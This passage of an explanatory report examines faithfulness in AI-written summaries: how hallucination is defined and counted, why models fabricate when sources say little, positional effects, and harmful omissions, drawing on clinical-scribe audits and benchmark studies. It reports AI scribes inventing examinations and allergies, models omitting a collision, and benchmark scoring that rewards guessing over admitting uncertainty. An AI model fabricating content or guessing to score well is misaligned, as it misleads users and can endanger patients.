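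The PDSQI-9 has a similar problem. It rewards summaries that combine separate findings into a conclusion. Its example is a patient who had a high blood-sugar result, had a prescription for metformin and admitted to not following dietary advice. The ideal answer is "poorly controlled diabetes due to suboptimal adherence to treatment and lifestyle changes", but none of those findings shows that the patient skipped the metformin, or that diet caused the poor control. Doctors who used the form often disagreed about when a summary needed this kind of synthesis, and were unanimous on only 8.5% of 117 summaries.

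Much of the disagreement stems from the different purposes summaries serve. People consult minutes and medical notes to find out what was said and decided, so a strict rule makes sense for them. Someone reading a summary of a news article may just want to understand the subject, and adding Juncker's correct title does no harm. A summariser can also satisfy both sides by marking an addition as background or a guess, so that the reader knows it did not come from the source.

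### FaithBench's two intermediate labels

*FaithBench* (2024), a collection of summaries with human annotations, takes a middle course. It counts unfaithful claims as hallucinations even when they are true, but its annotators could choose between three labels for a hallucination:

- *Unwanted*: the summary contradicts the article or adds something unsupported.
- *Benign*: common sense, logic or world knowledge supports the addition, "such that a reader finds it acceptable or welcomed".
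- *Questionable*: the "classification may differ depending on whom you ask".

According to Ding and colleagues, the benign and questionable labels were meant to handle ambiguous cases, which most earlier collections had ignored. With only two labels, an annotator who knows golf might mark the sentence about Nicklaus as faithful while another annotator marks it as a hallucination, and the data would not show why they disagreed.

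Ding and colleagues think the definitions are too vague to solve this, since they depend on what a reader would welcome. They found a summary that referred to the "2014 Man Booker Prize", although the article said only that the prize was in its 46th year. All the annotators had marked the summary as consistent with the article, when "benign" would have been the better label. Annotators also disagreed about the sentence about Villegas, which one of the four called benign and two called questionable. The sentence is wrong, so these three had used the intermediate labels for an error they had not fully worked out.

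### How the rule changes the error rate

The labels make it possible to count the same summaries under different rules. FaithBench covers 75 articles, each summarized by ten models. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) gave each of the 750 summaries the most severe label that a majority of its annotators supported. They counted 396 summaries as unwanted, 67 as questionable, 84 as benign and 203 as consistent.

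If only unwanted hallucinations count, 52.8% of the summaries in FaithBench contain an error. The rate rises to 61.7% if questionable ones count, and to 72.9% if benign ones also count. Tamber and colleagues left out the questionable and benign summaries when they tested detectors, and 66.1% of the remaining summaries contain an error. These rates are high because FaithBench deliberately uses articles on which automatic detectors disagreed.

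Other studies show similar gaps between a strict count and a lenient one:

| Study | What it counts | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Names, dates and numbers in BART summaries | 32.3% | 16.8% |
| Tamber and colleagues | Summaries in FaithBench | 72.9% | 52.8% |
| Ding and colleagues | Sentences by GPT-5 | about 22% | about 6% |
| Vachhani and colleagues | Claims in clinical notes | 35.2% | 9.1% |

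The choice of rule can change which model looks better. In Ding and colleagues' study, only 6% of GPT-5's sentences were fabricated or contradicted the article, but another 16% were out-dependent or ambiguous. A strict evaluator would therefore rate GPT-5 below a model that made somewhat more outright errors but added nothing from outside the article. The study used articles from FaithBench, so these rates are also for difficult material.

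The fall from 35.2% to 9.1% in the clinical study probably exaggerates the effect of accepting inferences. Vachhani and colleagues had a judge model check notes from 100 consultations twice, with different instructions. Under the strict instructions, it rejected "emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and "lisinopril" because the patient had used the brand name Zestril. Few researchers would call these translations hallucinations under any rule. The study does not report how much of the fall came from accepting translations rather than inferences.

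Human annotators put the rate at 10.4%, which Vachhani and colleagues take as evidence for the lenient instructions. But the judge's and annotators' averages can match even if they objected to different claims.

Most published figures cannot be recalculated this way. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) found that most papers on hallucination report a single error rate without separating the types, and that the share that define the term has fallen steadily since 2021.

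## Why do models fabricate when the source says little, and does the start of the input matter?

Suppose the recording of the pump meeting had failed after a few seconds, leaving only the first sentence of the record: "Priya opened the meeting at 10:00." A user gives a model this sentence and a minutes template with headings for decisions and action items. An accurate summary would have "none recorded" under both headings, but the model might instead fabricate a decision to approve last month's minutes and an action item for Priya to circulate the budget by Friday.

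Those details cannot come from the record. The four main explanations for them are the template, the patterns a model learned in training, flaws in the summaries it learned from, and tests that reward guessing. All four could contribute to a single invented action item.

### Headings with nothing to put under them

Clinical notes are a good place to look for a template's effect because their headings stay much the same whatever happened during the visit. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes and collected 565 notes. Language models searched the notes for possible errors, and a panel of models then tried to refute each one. A physician on the research team, working blind, checked 21 of the findings that survived and upheld 20. An outside clinician upheld all 12 findings in a separate sample.

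Some of the consultations took place by telephone, where a physical examination is impossible, but two of the three scribes still recorded examinations for some of them. On one call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the note included a physical-examination section describing the rash. In cases like this, the scribe recorded what the patient had reported as findings from an examination that never took place.

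The researchers found about 13 separate errors of this kind, in ten consultations. They could not calculate a rate, because they did not know how many of the other consultations were remote. The third scribe made no such errors in the findings that survived, which suggests that an empty heading makes fabrication more likely but does not force it. (That scribe also worked from transcripts, while the other two listened to audio, so the template may not be the only difference.)

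Researchers would have to summarise the same conversation with and without the empty heading to isolate the effect of a template. Fox and colleagues tested two templates with one scribe and found almost the same number of errors per note (0.447 and 0.461), but both templates were for clinical notes, and the comparison covered errors of every kind.

Headings can also help when a system uses them to search the source, because the search can return nothing if the source doesn't cover a section. *JYVA at BeTraC* (2026) describes a system that queries the conversation separately for each section of a medical note. Its developers think this probably kept the notes closer to what the speakers said, although they did not isolate the effect.

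A template leads to less fabrication when the source has something for every heading. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) tested letters that ask an insurer to approve a treatment. The prompts supplied all the clinical data, and none of the 135 letters contained an invented drug, clinical value or trial. This fits the idea that models fabricate to fill gaps, but the study did not include letters written from incomplete records for comparison.

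### Patterns learned in training

A template explains why a model writes something under "Decisions", but not what it writes. When the model has only the first sentence of the record, the probability of each next token depends far more on what usually appears in minutes. "The team agreed to" is a likely start for a section on decisions, and each plausible word makes another more likely to follow.

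Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a mathematical account of errors that arise this way. They start with a *base model*, which developers have trained to match a large body of text but not yet turned into an assistant. Their argument links generating valid statements to a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. In its basic form, the result is:

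err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here, err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the error rate of a classifier that uses the model's probabilities to separate valid statements from erroneous ones. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures the model's miscalibration, which is usually small at this stage.

Birthdays show how the formula works. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 incorrect ones, so |V|/|E| is small. If the training text contains no clue to someone's birthday, the classifier cannot distinguish the right date from the wrong ones. That makes err_iiv large, and the model must often generate a wrong date, even if every statement in the training text is true.

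The decisions of a particular meeting are like birthdays in this respect, because nothing in "Priya opened the meeting at 10:00" distinguishes the real decision from thousands of plausible ones. The theory counts "I don't know" as a valid answer, but a well-calibrated base model gives it only about as often as the training text does, and minutes with every heading blank are probably rare in that text.

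The theory does not imply that fabrication is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could answer only a fixed set of questions and respond "I don't know" to everything else. It would make no errors, but its output would no longer match the distribution of ordinary text.

Some errors in real notes seem to come from learned associations. In one chest-pain consultation that Fox and colleagues examined, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. Aspirin is readily associated with chest pain, and a false record of an allergy could lead a doctor to withhold it from a patient who needs it. The scribes also invented patients' names or sexes in notes from 34 consultations. They had no access to patient records, which might have supplied those details in a real clinic.

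Associations explain other cases less well. One note described a patient as "a 32-year-old woman", although he had given his name as John Smith. Another called a patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug, when the patient's name was inaudible. The scribe that wrote the second note worked from audio, so faulty speech recognition may have supplied the word before summarising began.

Hospital staff have reported additions that fit the pattern better. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of clinicians after a 16-week trial in Australia in 2024. Of the 43 who replied, 47% had noticed hallucinations, including drug allergies, medicines, blood pressure, living arrangements and smoking status that nobody had discussed. Clinical notes commonly contain all of these. The 47% is a share of clinicians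 rather than notes, and only a fifth of those who reported hallucinations said they were frequent.

A model can add a detail from a learned pattern rather than a remembered fact. For example, it can write that a patient smokes without having read anything about that patient, because notes often record smoking. This may be why Ravichander and colleagues found no evidence in the training data for the additions they tried to trace, but they did not test that explanation. Zahraei and colleagues tested sources that contradicted what models had learned, not sources that lacked the information. A more direct test would delete one detail from a source and compare the model's replacement with its guess when it has no source.

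### Training summaries that contain unsupported facts

A model can also learn to add facts by imitating summaries that add them. The BBC articles that Maynez and colleagues used came from XSum, a dataset that pairs each article with a one-sentence summary. The summary is the article's own introductory sentence, and the source is the rest of the article.

Journalists often put a full name, a job title or a date in the introductory sentence and do not repeat it. When that sentence is removed from the source and used as the "correct" summary, the summary contains details that the source no longer supports. A model trained on many such pairs learns to supply details that are missing from its input. Unsupported additions like Mr Juncker's first name and title are what one would expect from that training.

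This explanation best fits older systems like BART, which developers trained specifically on summarisation datasets. General-purpose models learn from much more varied material, and the evidence here doesn't show how much such pairs still affect them.

Training on medical notes could cause the same problem. Doctors in the Australian trial said they added details to their notes from patients' earlier records, as well as details they had not said aloud. Those additions are legitimate, but they mean that the finished notes contain many facts that the transcripts do not support. A model trained on transcripts paired with these notes could learn to add unsupported facts, as with XSum.

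### Scoring that rewards guesses

Developers train base models further, partly to reduce their errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests work against this by rewarding guesses. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with even a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

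In a review of ten widely used benchmarks, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its scoring guide could still rank an admission of uncertainty below a fair answer that contained hallucinations. A model optimised for such tests may learn to guess in general.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for a guess is then:

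*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.9, for example, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model gains by answering only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

In a summary, "not stated" is the equivalent of "I don't know". An evaluator who rewards complete minutes but never checks them against the record would favour an invented budget over "none recorded". The argument is weaker where evaluators also check faithfulness, because the invented budget would then lose points.

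The ten benchmarks mostly cover examination questions, mathematics, reasoning and programming, and none is a dedicated summarisation test. Kalai and colleagues show that the benchmarks' scoring rules favour guesses, but they did not test whether a habit of guessing carries over to summaries.

### What happens when requested content is missing

A more direct approach is to ask for something the source does not contain. Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, gave models sets of two to ten news articles or conversations, each about 750 words long. They asked for a summary of what the documents said about a subtopic that fitted the general theme but that none of the documents discussed. They told the models to answer "No insights found" if nothing was relevant.

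GPT-3.5 Turbo still produced a summary about 79% of the time on the conversations, and GPT-4o did so up to 44% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B did best, correctly declining about 71% of the time on news. Permission to leave a summary blank was not enough to make these models do it, though they are all old now and the rates are of historical interest.

The 79% is the rate at which models failed to decline, and the experiment did not measure how much of the content was invented. The rate of fabrication may have been much lower, since a model that ignored the instruction could have written accurately about another subtopic. Belem and colleagues also examined more than 700 statements from their other tests, in which the requested subtopic was present. In the news summaries, fabrications made up at most 9% of any model's errors. Far more often, the models wrote something too general or included material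 that did not meet the instructions.

A source can contain little about what the user asked for and still be thousands of words long. The sources here were not short, and the models declined less often as the number of documents increased, so longer sources made the failure more common. It can be easier to notice that a single sentence contains no decisions than to establish that ten documents never mention a subtopic.

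Hao, Yu and You (2025), in *Beyond Facts*, removed whole documents instead. Their test set, FaithQA, has about 15,000 questions that each need several texts to answer, one of which is missing. In one task, the model must summarise and compare three articles but has only two. The right response is to point out the gap, then ask for the missing article or refuse. In an extreme example, GPT-4o invented a summary when asked to summarise an article that was not attached.

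Hao and colleagues attribute this to the model misreading the request and proceeding as if the missing text were there. This mistake differs from filling a heading with a likely detail, although the result can look the same. It is also easier to fix, since software can check that every attachment has arrived before the model starts.

BN, Shing and colleagues (2025) studied smaller gaps in *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization*. They built a dataset, Leave-N-out, by systematically removing facts from conversations between patients and clinicians to induce hallucinations in the summaries. They also collected hallucinations that arose naturally in medical summaries. A detector's performance on the first set did not reliably predict its performance on the second, so natural hallucinations probably involve more than a missing fact. They designed the datasets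 to test detectors, not to measure how often models fill gaps.

The scribe audit by Fox and colleagues, the most recent evidence, shows that deployed products were still filling gaps with invented details in August 2026. The researchers did not delete content and compare the results, so the audit does not replicate these experiments. They also did not count how often a scribe correctly marked a detail as unknown, so the audit cannot show how often a gap leads to an invention.

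### How a bank handles short calls

NatWest, a British bank, met this problem in its system for summarising calls between customers and advisers, which Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025) describe in *AUTOSUMM*. The system initially used GPT-3.5 Turbo and handled about 12,000 conversations a month. Every summary had to cover six themes: actions, hard facts, soft facts, queries, financial objectives and portfolio position. Hard facts include the client's tolerance for risk, and soft facts are details of their personal situation.

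In a pilot with ten advisers, shorter conversations led to worse summaries and more hallucinations. The team decided that such calls rarely contained much information anyway, so it stopped summarising any call that lasted under three minutes or had a transcript of fewer than 50 words.

The required length may have added to the problem. The expected summary for any call of up to 15 minutes was 100 to 150 words, so a call with a 50-word transcript would have needed a summary at least twice that long. Gupta and colleagues do not say whether length or the six themes caused the hallucinations, and they report no separate error rate for short calls. Their observation supports the idea that models fabricate when the source says little, but it is not a controlled test.

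The pilot also showed why developers may avoid blank fields. Some summaries included the phrase "No Financial Information Present", mostly after calls where nobody mentioned a specific sum. Advisers found the phrase confusing when the rest of the summary had the content they expected, so the team changed the prompt to remove it. A more precise message, such as "No amounts mentioned", might have marked the gap without confusing them.

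A call can pass the length filter and still contain nothing about a theme. For these calls, the bank has a detector that compares names, dates and amounts in the summary with the transcript, then checks whether the transcript supports the doubtful sentences. The detector agreed with human labels in 75 of 76 cases, but only six or seven of those cases were hallucinations, too few to show how reliably it catches them.

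### Position in the source

Some users suspect that models fabricate more at the start. This could mean the start of the source or the start of the summary, and the evidence differs for each.

Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, studied whether faithfulness depends on position in the source. They gave models sets of documents, or long papers divided into sections, and used an automatic checker to match each summary sentence to the document that best supported it. By this measure, most models summarised the first and last documents more faithfully than the middle ones in four of the six collections.

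They also changed the order of the documents to put the most important ones at the start, in the middle or at the end. GPT-4o's faithfulness scores varied by collection:

| Collection | Important documents at the start | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv (scientific papers) | 91.5% | 92.2% | 91.7% |
| PubMed (medical papers) | 92.6% | 93.4% | 92.2% |
| MultiNews (news) | 90.0% | 89.0% | 90.6% |
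| MultiXScience (scientific abstracts) | 67.6% | 62.1% | 68.2% |
| SummHay (100 documents per set) | 62.7% | 66.5% | 84.6% |

Order made little difference in the first three collections. In SummHay, where each set has about 88,000 words, the start was the worst place for important material. Wan and colleagues suggest that models concentrate on the end when the input is very long. The start of the source can therefore matter, but this result comes from very long inputs rather than sources that say little.

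In another of their experiments, models received one document, then two, and so on up to at least five. In MultiXScience, where documents average only about 160 words, faithfulness was highest with the fewest documents. In MultiNews, whose documents are much longer, faithfulness rose for most models as they received more. So a short source does not cause fabrication by itself. A 160-word abstract contains plenty for an ordinary summary, whereas the first sentence of the pump meeting contains no decisions to list.

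These results are better evidence about misreadings than about fabrications, because a claim with no basis in the source has no position there. Matching such a claim to the document that best supports it only shows which document resembles it most.

### Position in the summary

Errors in a summary tend to occur near the end. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, tested four models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, on sources of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They split each summary into single facts, scored how well the source supported each one and averaged the scores for each fifth of the summary. In long summaries of 3,000-token Wikipedia articles, Llama's average score fell from 0.75 in the first fifth to 0.58 in the last.

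Long summaries, which could be up to 30% as long as the source, declined more towards the end than summaries of 100 to 200 words. The length of the source had no consistent effect on this decline.

Unlike the other models, Mistral 7B often scored lowest at the beginning, for example 0.75 in the first fifth and 0.81 in the last for 2,000-token articles. Belem and colleagues also found a small exception in their bullet-point summaries. Accuracy generally declined down the list, but it rose over the first three points because models often opened with broad introductory remarks. Filler can therefore lower accuracy at the start of a summary, even if the largest decline comes later.

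Yang and colleagues considered two causes for the decline. The first was that summaries naturally leave less important and less well-supported material for the end. This cannot be the whole explanation, because human-written summaries of news articles dipped in the middle and then recovered. The second was *attention*, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it computes the next one. Llama gave nearly four times as much attention to the final sentence of its summary as to the first or middle one, while Mistral gave all three about equal attention. The researchers link hallucination to a shift of attention from the source to the model's own text. The comparison between the two models suggests such a link, but it shows only a correlation.

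Models could also fabricate near the end of a long summary because they have covered the main points and have little left to say, but still have several hundred words to write. The worse results for longer summaries fit this idea, but the researchers did not test it separately.

Dividing the source into chunks, summarising each one and merging the results helped Llama, raising the score for the last fifth from 0.64 to 0.75. But Wan and colleagues found that with GPT-4o, merging produced less faithful summaries than a single prompt. Their summaries were mostly around 200 words long, so there was less decline at the end to correct.

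### Summaries made while a meeting is in progress

A running summary has little source text to draw on at the start of the input. A tool that summarises a meeting after one minute may have only greetings to work with. If it invents an agenda, the cause could be the lack of content rather than the content's position at the start.

Schneider, Turchi and Waibel (2025), in *Policies and Evaluation for Online Meeting Summarization*, tested several ways to summarize a meeting while it is in progress. One method told GPT-4 to write two or three bullet points about every chunk of the meeting, however little it contained. Another told it to add one sentence at a time and, from the second chunk onward, let it reply "No update necessary" when a chunk did not justify one. The prompt for the first chunk asked only for a one-sentence summary, so the model had no approved way to decline when declining was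 most likely to be appropriate.

Two people rated some of the summaries produced after 40% of each meeting. The three systems they assessed averaged 3.4 to 3.7 out of 5, compared with 3.6 to 4.4 for the same systems' final summaries. The ratings covered adequacy, fluency and relevance but not fabrication, and 40% of a real meeting is still a lot of source text.

The automatic scores are weak evidence against widespread early fabrication. Schneider and colleagues compared the words in each partial summary with a human summary of the whole meeting. For almost all systems, the share of matching words fell as the meeting went on. If the early summaries had been full of fabrications, their share should have been low from the start. The evidence is weak because an invented sentence about a project or a budget could easily share words with the human summary.

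Min and Song (2026), in *Don't Scroll Back*, studied a related problem with more recent models. They summarised five-minute windows of long conversations, where a remark such as "let's go with the second one" makes sense only with earlier context. Their system finds such gaps and searches the history for the missing information, so the model doesn't have to guess. But they excluded windows with less than 7,000 tokens of history, or roughly the first 35 minutes, so they did not test the opening of a conversation, where there is no history to search.

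None of these studies measured fabrication in the first minutes of a meeting. A lack of content could plausibly explain early fabrication, and a fairly simple experiment could test this. Researchers could take the opening 100 words of a long meeting, 100 equally uninformative words from later in the same meeting and a complete meeting of 100 words, then summarise all three with the same template. Similar fabrication rates would suggest that the lack of content is responsible, while a higher rate for only the opening words would suggest that position has its own effect.

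An early fabrication can still do more damage than a late one, whatever its cause. Some of the methods that Schneider and colleagues tested keep the earlier summary fixed and only add to it. If the summary opens with a false sentence about the team meeting to approve the budget, that sentence stays even after the discussion turns out to be about pumps. Their full-rewriting method summarises the whole transcript again after each chunk, so it can drop the mistake. But it processed about 12 times as many tokens as the meeting contained and often changed text that users had already read.

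## When does missing information count as an error?

A summary has to leave things out, so an omission isn't automatically an error. Doctors, for example, leave out most of a patient's record when they summarise it. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) compared the notes from 5,000 hospital admissions with the summaries clinicians wrote. GPT-5-mini labelled 63.5% of the 2.9 million sentences in the notes as entirely absent from the summaries.

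Lin and colleagues count information as an omission only if it belongs in the summary and the summary does not cover it. An evaluator can check whether the information is covered by comparing two texts, but needs to know what the summary is for to decide whether it belongs there.

### What makes an omission harmful

Suppose a buyer will read a summary of the pump meeting before deciding whether to place an order. Some omissions would affect that decision much more than others:

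| Left out of the summary | What the buyer might do as a result |
|---|---|
| The meeting opened at 10:00 | Nothing different |
| Marco asked for a second supplier | Order without looking for another supplier |
| The March test failed on 2 of 40 runs | Order without knowing about the failures |
| No decision was made | Take Priya's remark about 500 units as approval |

Different readers need different details. Someone checking when the meeting room was in use needs the starting time and can ignore the decision. An evaluator therefore has to decide what the summary is for before looking for omissions, or almost any summary could pass or fail.

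A length limit can also justify an omission, but only if the summary uses the space for something at least as important. With a ten-word limit, "Pump failed 2 of 40 March runs; no decision yet" can leave out the supplier and the 500 units without error. A ten-word summary that included the starting time but left out the decision would still contain an error.

The seriousness of an omission depends on what the reader will do next. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) includes a prompt for a model to find omissions in answers to medical questions and grade each one by its possible harm to the patient, from "none" to "high". The same scale could work for clinical summaries. But under this prompt the model must also look for the smallest omission that could do even slight harm, and a summary that met that standard might be nearly as long as the record.

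Lin and colleagues use clinicians' past choices to decide what belongs in a summary. They trained a model to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would have covered. For a new patient, this model ranks the sentences, and a language model checks whether the summary covers the top 100. Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked possible omissions for each of 25 summaries written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 of the ten as clinically meaningful omissions, compared with 3.3 when a language model judged importance instead. Past choices are an imperfect guide, because a clinician in a hurry may have left out something important.

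### Missing facts and vague ones

A summary can leave a fact out entirely, or it can mention the fact without enough detail. Leaving out the March test would be a total omission. "The pump had some failures in March" would give insufficient detail to the buyer, who might accept 2 failures in 40 runs but not 20.

Lin and colleagues use three labels that help to separate these cases. The content of a sentence in the source can be absent from the summary, indirectly reflected in it or directly stated. In their example, a summary gives a flare of bronchiectasis, a lung disease, as the likely cause of a patient's symptoms. A sentence in the notes about three days of worsening breathlessness is labelled as indirectly reflected, because the summary covers the illness but not the timing. Their detector reports only sentences that are completely absent, so it would not flag a summary that was merely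 vague.

Lost detail can matter long after a summary is written. In *MemFail*, Garg, Song and colleagues (2026) tested four memory systems, which store information from an assistant's conversations for later use. They give the example of a user who is "deathly allergic to peanuts". If the system stores only "allergic to peanuts", the record no longer shows how severe the allergy is.

Some of their tests used short essays about invented characters who do something only under a certain condition. One character, Thorne, builds clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The stored notes recorded that he builds automatons and keeps a motivation chart, but omitted the threshold. GPT-5-mini then had to use those notes to answer whether he would start building at 5 out of 10. It replied that he probably wouldn't begin a full build but might do a small related task, when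 the correct answer was no.

The harder version of this test spread the behaviour and its condition across three sentences. All four systems altered the information or lost critical details. Using a stronger language model inside the memory system did not improve accuracy on most tasks. Garg and colleagues also tried storing each conversation word for word, which rules out summarising errors. That method did best on the conditional questions but did poorly when an answer required several scattered facts.

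Garg and colleagues designed these tests to provoke failures, so the results do not show how often memory systems fail in ordinary use. They do illustrate the difficulty of summarising a conversation before knowing what questions the summary will need to answer. Minutes present the same difficulty, since someone may consult them months later for a reason nobody expected. It seems fair to count an omission as an error only if the writer could have foreseen that a reader would need the missing information.

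(If a summary keeps a claim but drops its condition, as with Thorne, the claim is also out-of-context information.)

### Why the evaluator has to search the source

An evaluator has to start from the source and look for each important item in the summary, because an omission leaves "no output span to inspect" (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026, *COVERAGE-TRACE*).

Karkehabadi and colleagues automate part of this search by changing one fact in the source and measuring whether the summary still fits. For example, they might replace "No decision was made" in the meeting record with "The order was approved". A summary that includes "nothing was decided" should then become less probable. A summary that leaves out the decision should be affected much less. The change is:

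Δ = ℓ(*S* | *X*) − ℓ(*S* | *X*′)

Here, *X* is the original source, *X*′ is the altered source and *S* is the summary, which stays the same. ℓ is the average log-probability that a language model assigns to the summary's tokens. A small Δ suggests that the summary omits the fact.

They tested this on 80 pairs of summaries from QMSum, a collection of meeting transcripts. One summary in each pair contained a particular fact, such as a quantity or the reason for a decision, and the other left it out. They measured how well the method ranked the summaries with omissions above the others, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The method scored between 0.764 and 0.825, depending on the language model, when it used several altered versions of each source where possible. Repeatedly asking a model whether anything was missing scored 0.552.

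However, the method reacts to changes in wording that don't change the meaning. With one altered version per fact, it scored 0.713 to 0.779, but correcting for this sensitivity lowered the range to 0.591 to 0.624. It also tests only facts that someone has already selected, so it cannot be used to determine what the summary should have included.

### Omissions also depend on the choice of source

An evaluator has to decide what counts as the source before searching for omissions. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* shows how much this choice can matter. Ten pharmacists wore smart glasses to record simulated conversations about medicines, and the researchers ran the recordings through an AI scribe twice, once with video and once with only the sound.

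The scribe missed 358 details without video and 10 with it. Without video, accuracy on the strength and form of medicines fell from 97% to 28%, while accuracy on the reason for taking them stayed at 99%. This is probably because people said why they took a medicine, but its strength was often only on the packet.

If nobody mentioned a medicine's strength, it counts as missing from the summary only when the source is the whole visit, not just the conversation. The study treated the whole visit as the source, which makes sense for a medication history because the next pharmacist needs to know the strength even if nobody said it. But the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of video in ordinary visits, because the researchers had refined their instructions using video recordings and the medicine packets were present in every interview.

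Fixed headings can encourage a model to invent content, but they can also make omissions easier to find, as the scribe's form did. When the video version missed a detail, it marked that detail as missing, so a pharmacist could look for it in the recording. If a paragraph left out a drug's strength, the pharmacist might not notice that anything was missing.

### Crash summaries that left out the crash

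*AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) describes a more extreme case. When AI models summarised animated videos of a car hitting a pedestrian, most of the summaries did not mention the collision.

SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes the experiment, which used two almost identical clips, one with a stop sign at the junction and the other with a yield sign. ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarised both clips five times. Nineteen of the 20 summaries left out the collision, and on average the summaries omitted 51.6% of the event's central details.

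A length limit cannot excuse omitting the collision, because it was the main event and the prompt asked for at least 300 words about a 25-second clip. Many summaries also had other errors, and 60% added things that were not in the video, such as extra vehicles. In one summary, the pedestrian never entered the road.

The source was video, so the models may have omitted the collision because they didn't recognise it, rather than because they selected the wrong details to include. The omission rate therefore shouldn't be applied to summaries of written records, and it comes from only two clips and one prompt. In either case, someone relying on the summary wouldn't learn about the collision.

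Sim and colleagues then tested how a misleading summary affects people's memory of an event they have seen. Participants watched one of the clips, returned 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary, and then took a test of 12 two-choice questions. The critical question was whether the car had approached a stop sign or a yield sign.

To make the misleading summaries, the researchers edited AI-generated ones so that people who had seen a stop sign read about a yield sign, and vice versa. Among the 328 participants in the results, 83.6% of those who read an accurate summary answered the question correctly, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. Guessing would give about 50%, so the misleading summaries did more than make people unsure. Participants still remembered other parts of the video well, and 96.6% recalled whether it was day or night.

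Participants accepted the false detail just as often whether the researchers told them an AI or a human had written the summary, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026).

The memory experiment tested incorrect information, not missing information, because the summary replaced one sign with another. The experiment cannot show whether viewers would be less likely to remember the collision after reading a summary that omitted it. A direct test would remove an event from an otherwise accurate summary and then ask viewers whether it had happened.

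### Is an omission unfaithful?

Some evaluators would say omissions make a summary less useful but not less faithful. This follows from the definition of hallucination by Liu, Gangal and colleagues, which requires at least one false claim. Evaluation tools often make the same distinction. Karkehabadi and colleagues explain that factuality measures mainly check whether the source supports what a summary contains, while completeness measures check whether it includes the expected information.

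Completeness is scored separately from faithfulness because judging an omission depends partly on the evaluator's opinion of what mattered. Anyone can compare "12 of 40 runs" with the record and see that it is wrong, but two careful readers could disagree about whether the summary needed Marco's request for a second supplier. Separate scores let readers see which part of the evaluation depends on such opinions.

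But a summary can mislead using only true sentences. Consider this one:

> Marco reported on the March test of the new pump. Priya said that if the April test passed, the team might order 500 units.

Both sentences are accurate, and the second keeps Priya's condition. Yet a buyer could reasonably conclude that the March test went well and that the team was waiting only for the April result before placing an order. The record shows two failed runs, a request for a second supplier and no decision. Someone checking each claim would find no errors, even though the summary gives a false impression of the meeting.

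Evaluators can judge an omission by what a reader would believe after reading the summary. If the summary leaves out the starting time, the reader doesn't know when the meeting began, which is a gap in quality. If it leaves out the failures and the lack of a decision, the reader may form a false belief about the pump or the order. That omission makes the summary unfaithful in the ordinary sense, even if a claim-by-claim definition excludes it. The line will not always be clear, since readers make different assumptions, but evaluators could test it by asking people questions after they read the summary. "The summary doesn't say" would indicate a gap, while a confident wrong answer would indicate that the omission had misled the reader.

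Whichever term evaluators choose, they need to count omissions, because a check for unsupported claims alone would miss them. Lin and colleagues cite a review of 147 AI-generated summaries of patients' charts in which clinicians found 5 hallucinations and 46 omissions.

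## How can accurate information mislead when taken out of context?

A summary can repeat a detail accurately and still mislead if it leaves out the conditions attached to it. For example, if Priya said the team might order 500 units if the April test passed, and the summary says only that the team might order 500 units, a buyer who reads it has no reason to wait for the test.

A condition is only one of the things a summary can drop:

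| What the summary drops | Example in a summary | What a reader might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The condition: "if the April test passed" | "Priya said the team might order 500 units" | The order does not depend on a test |
| The hedge: "might" | "If the April test passes, order 500 units" | The team has approved the order, subject to the test |
| The speaker: the supplier, as reported by Dana | "The failures were due to a faulty seal" | The team has established the cause |
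| The date: March | "The new pump failed on 2 of 40 test runs" | The latest test went badly, even if April's went well |
| The group studied: 40 runs of the new pump | "Pump failure rate: 5%" | All the company's pumps fail 5% of the time |

The failure rate would be imprecise even for the new pump, because with two failures in 40 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.6% to 17%. A reader can tell that the test was small from "2 of 40" but not from "5%".

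### Another meaning of "out of context"

Many papers use "out-of-context error" for content that is absent from the source, which the FRANK scheme calls an "out of article error". By that definition, "The pump is made in Turin" is an out-of-context error. In this report, that sentence is a fabrication, and "out of context" describes a detail that is in the source but has lost its context in the summary. A paper's rate of "out-of-context errors" may therefore measure how often a model invents content, not how often it drops a condition.

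### Scientific findings that become too broad

Research findings depend heavily on context because they come from studies of particular people, doses and periods. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined how often models omit these limits from summaries. They compared 4,900 summaries with their sources, which were 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles.

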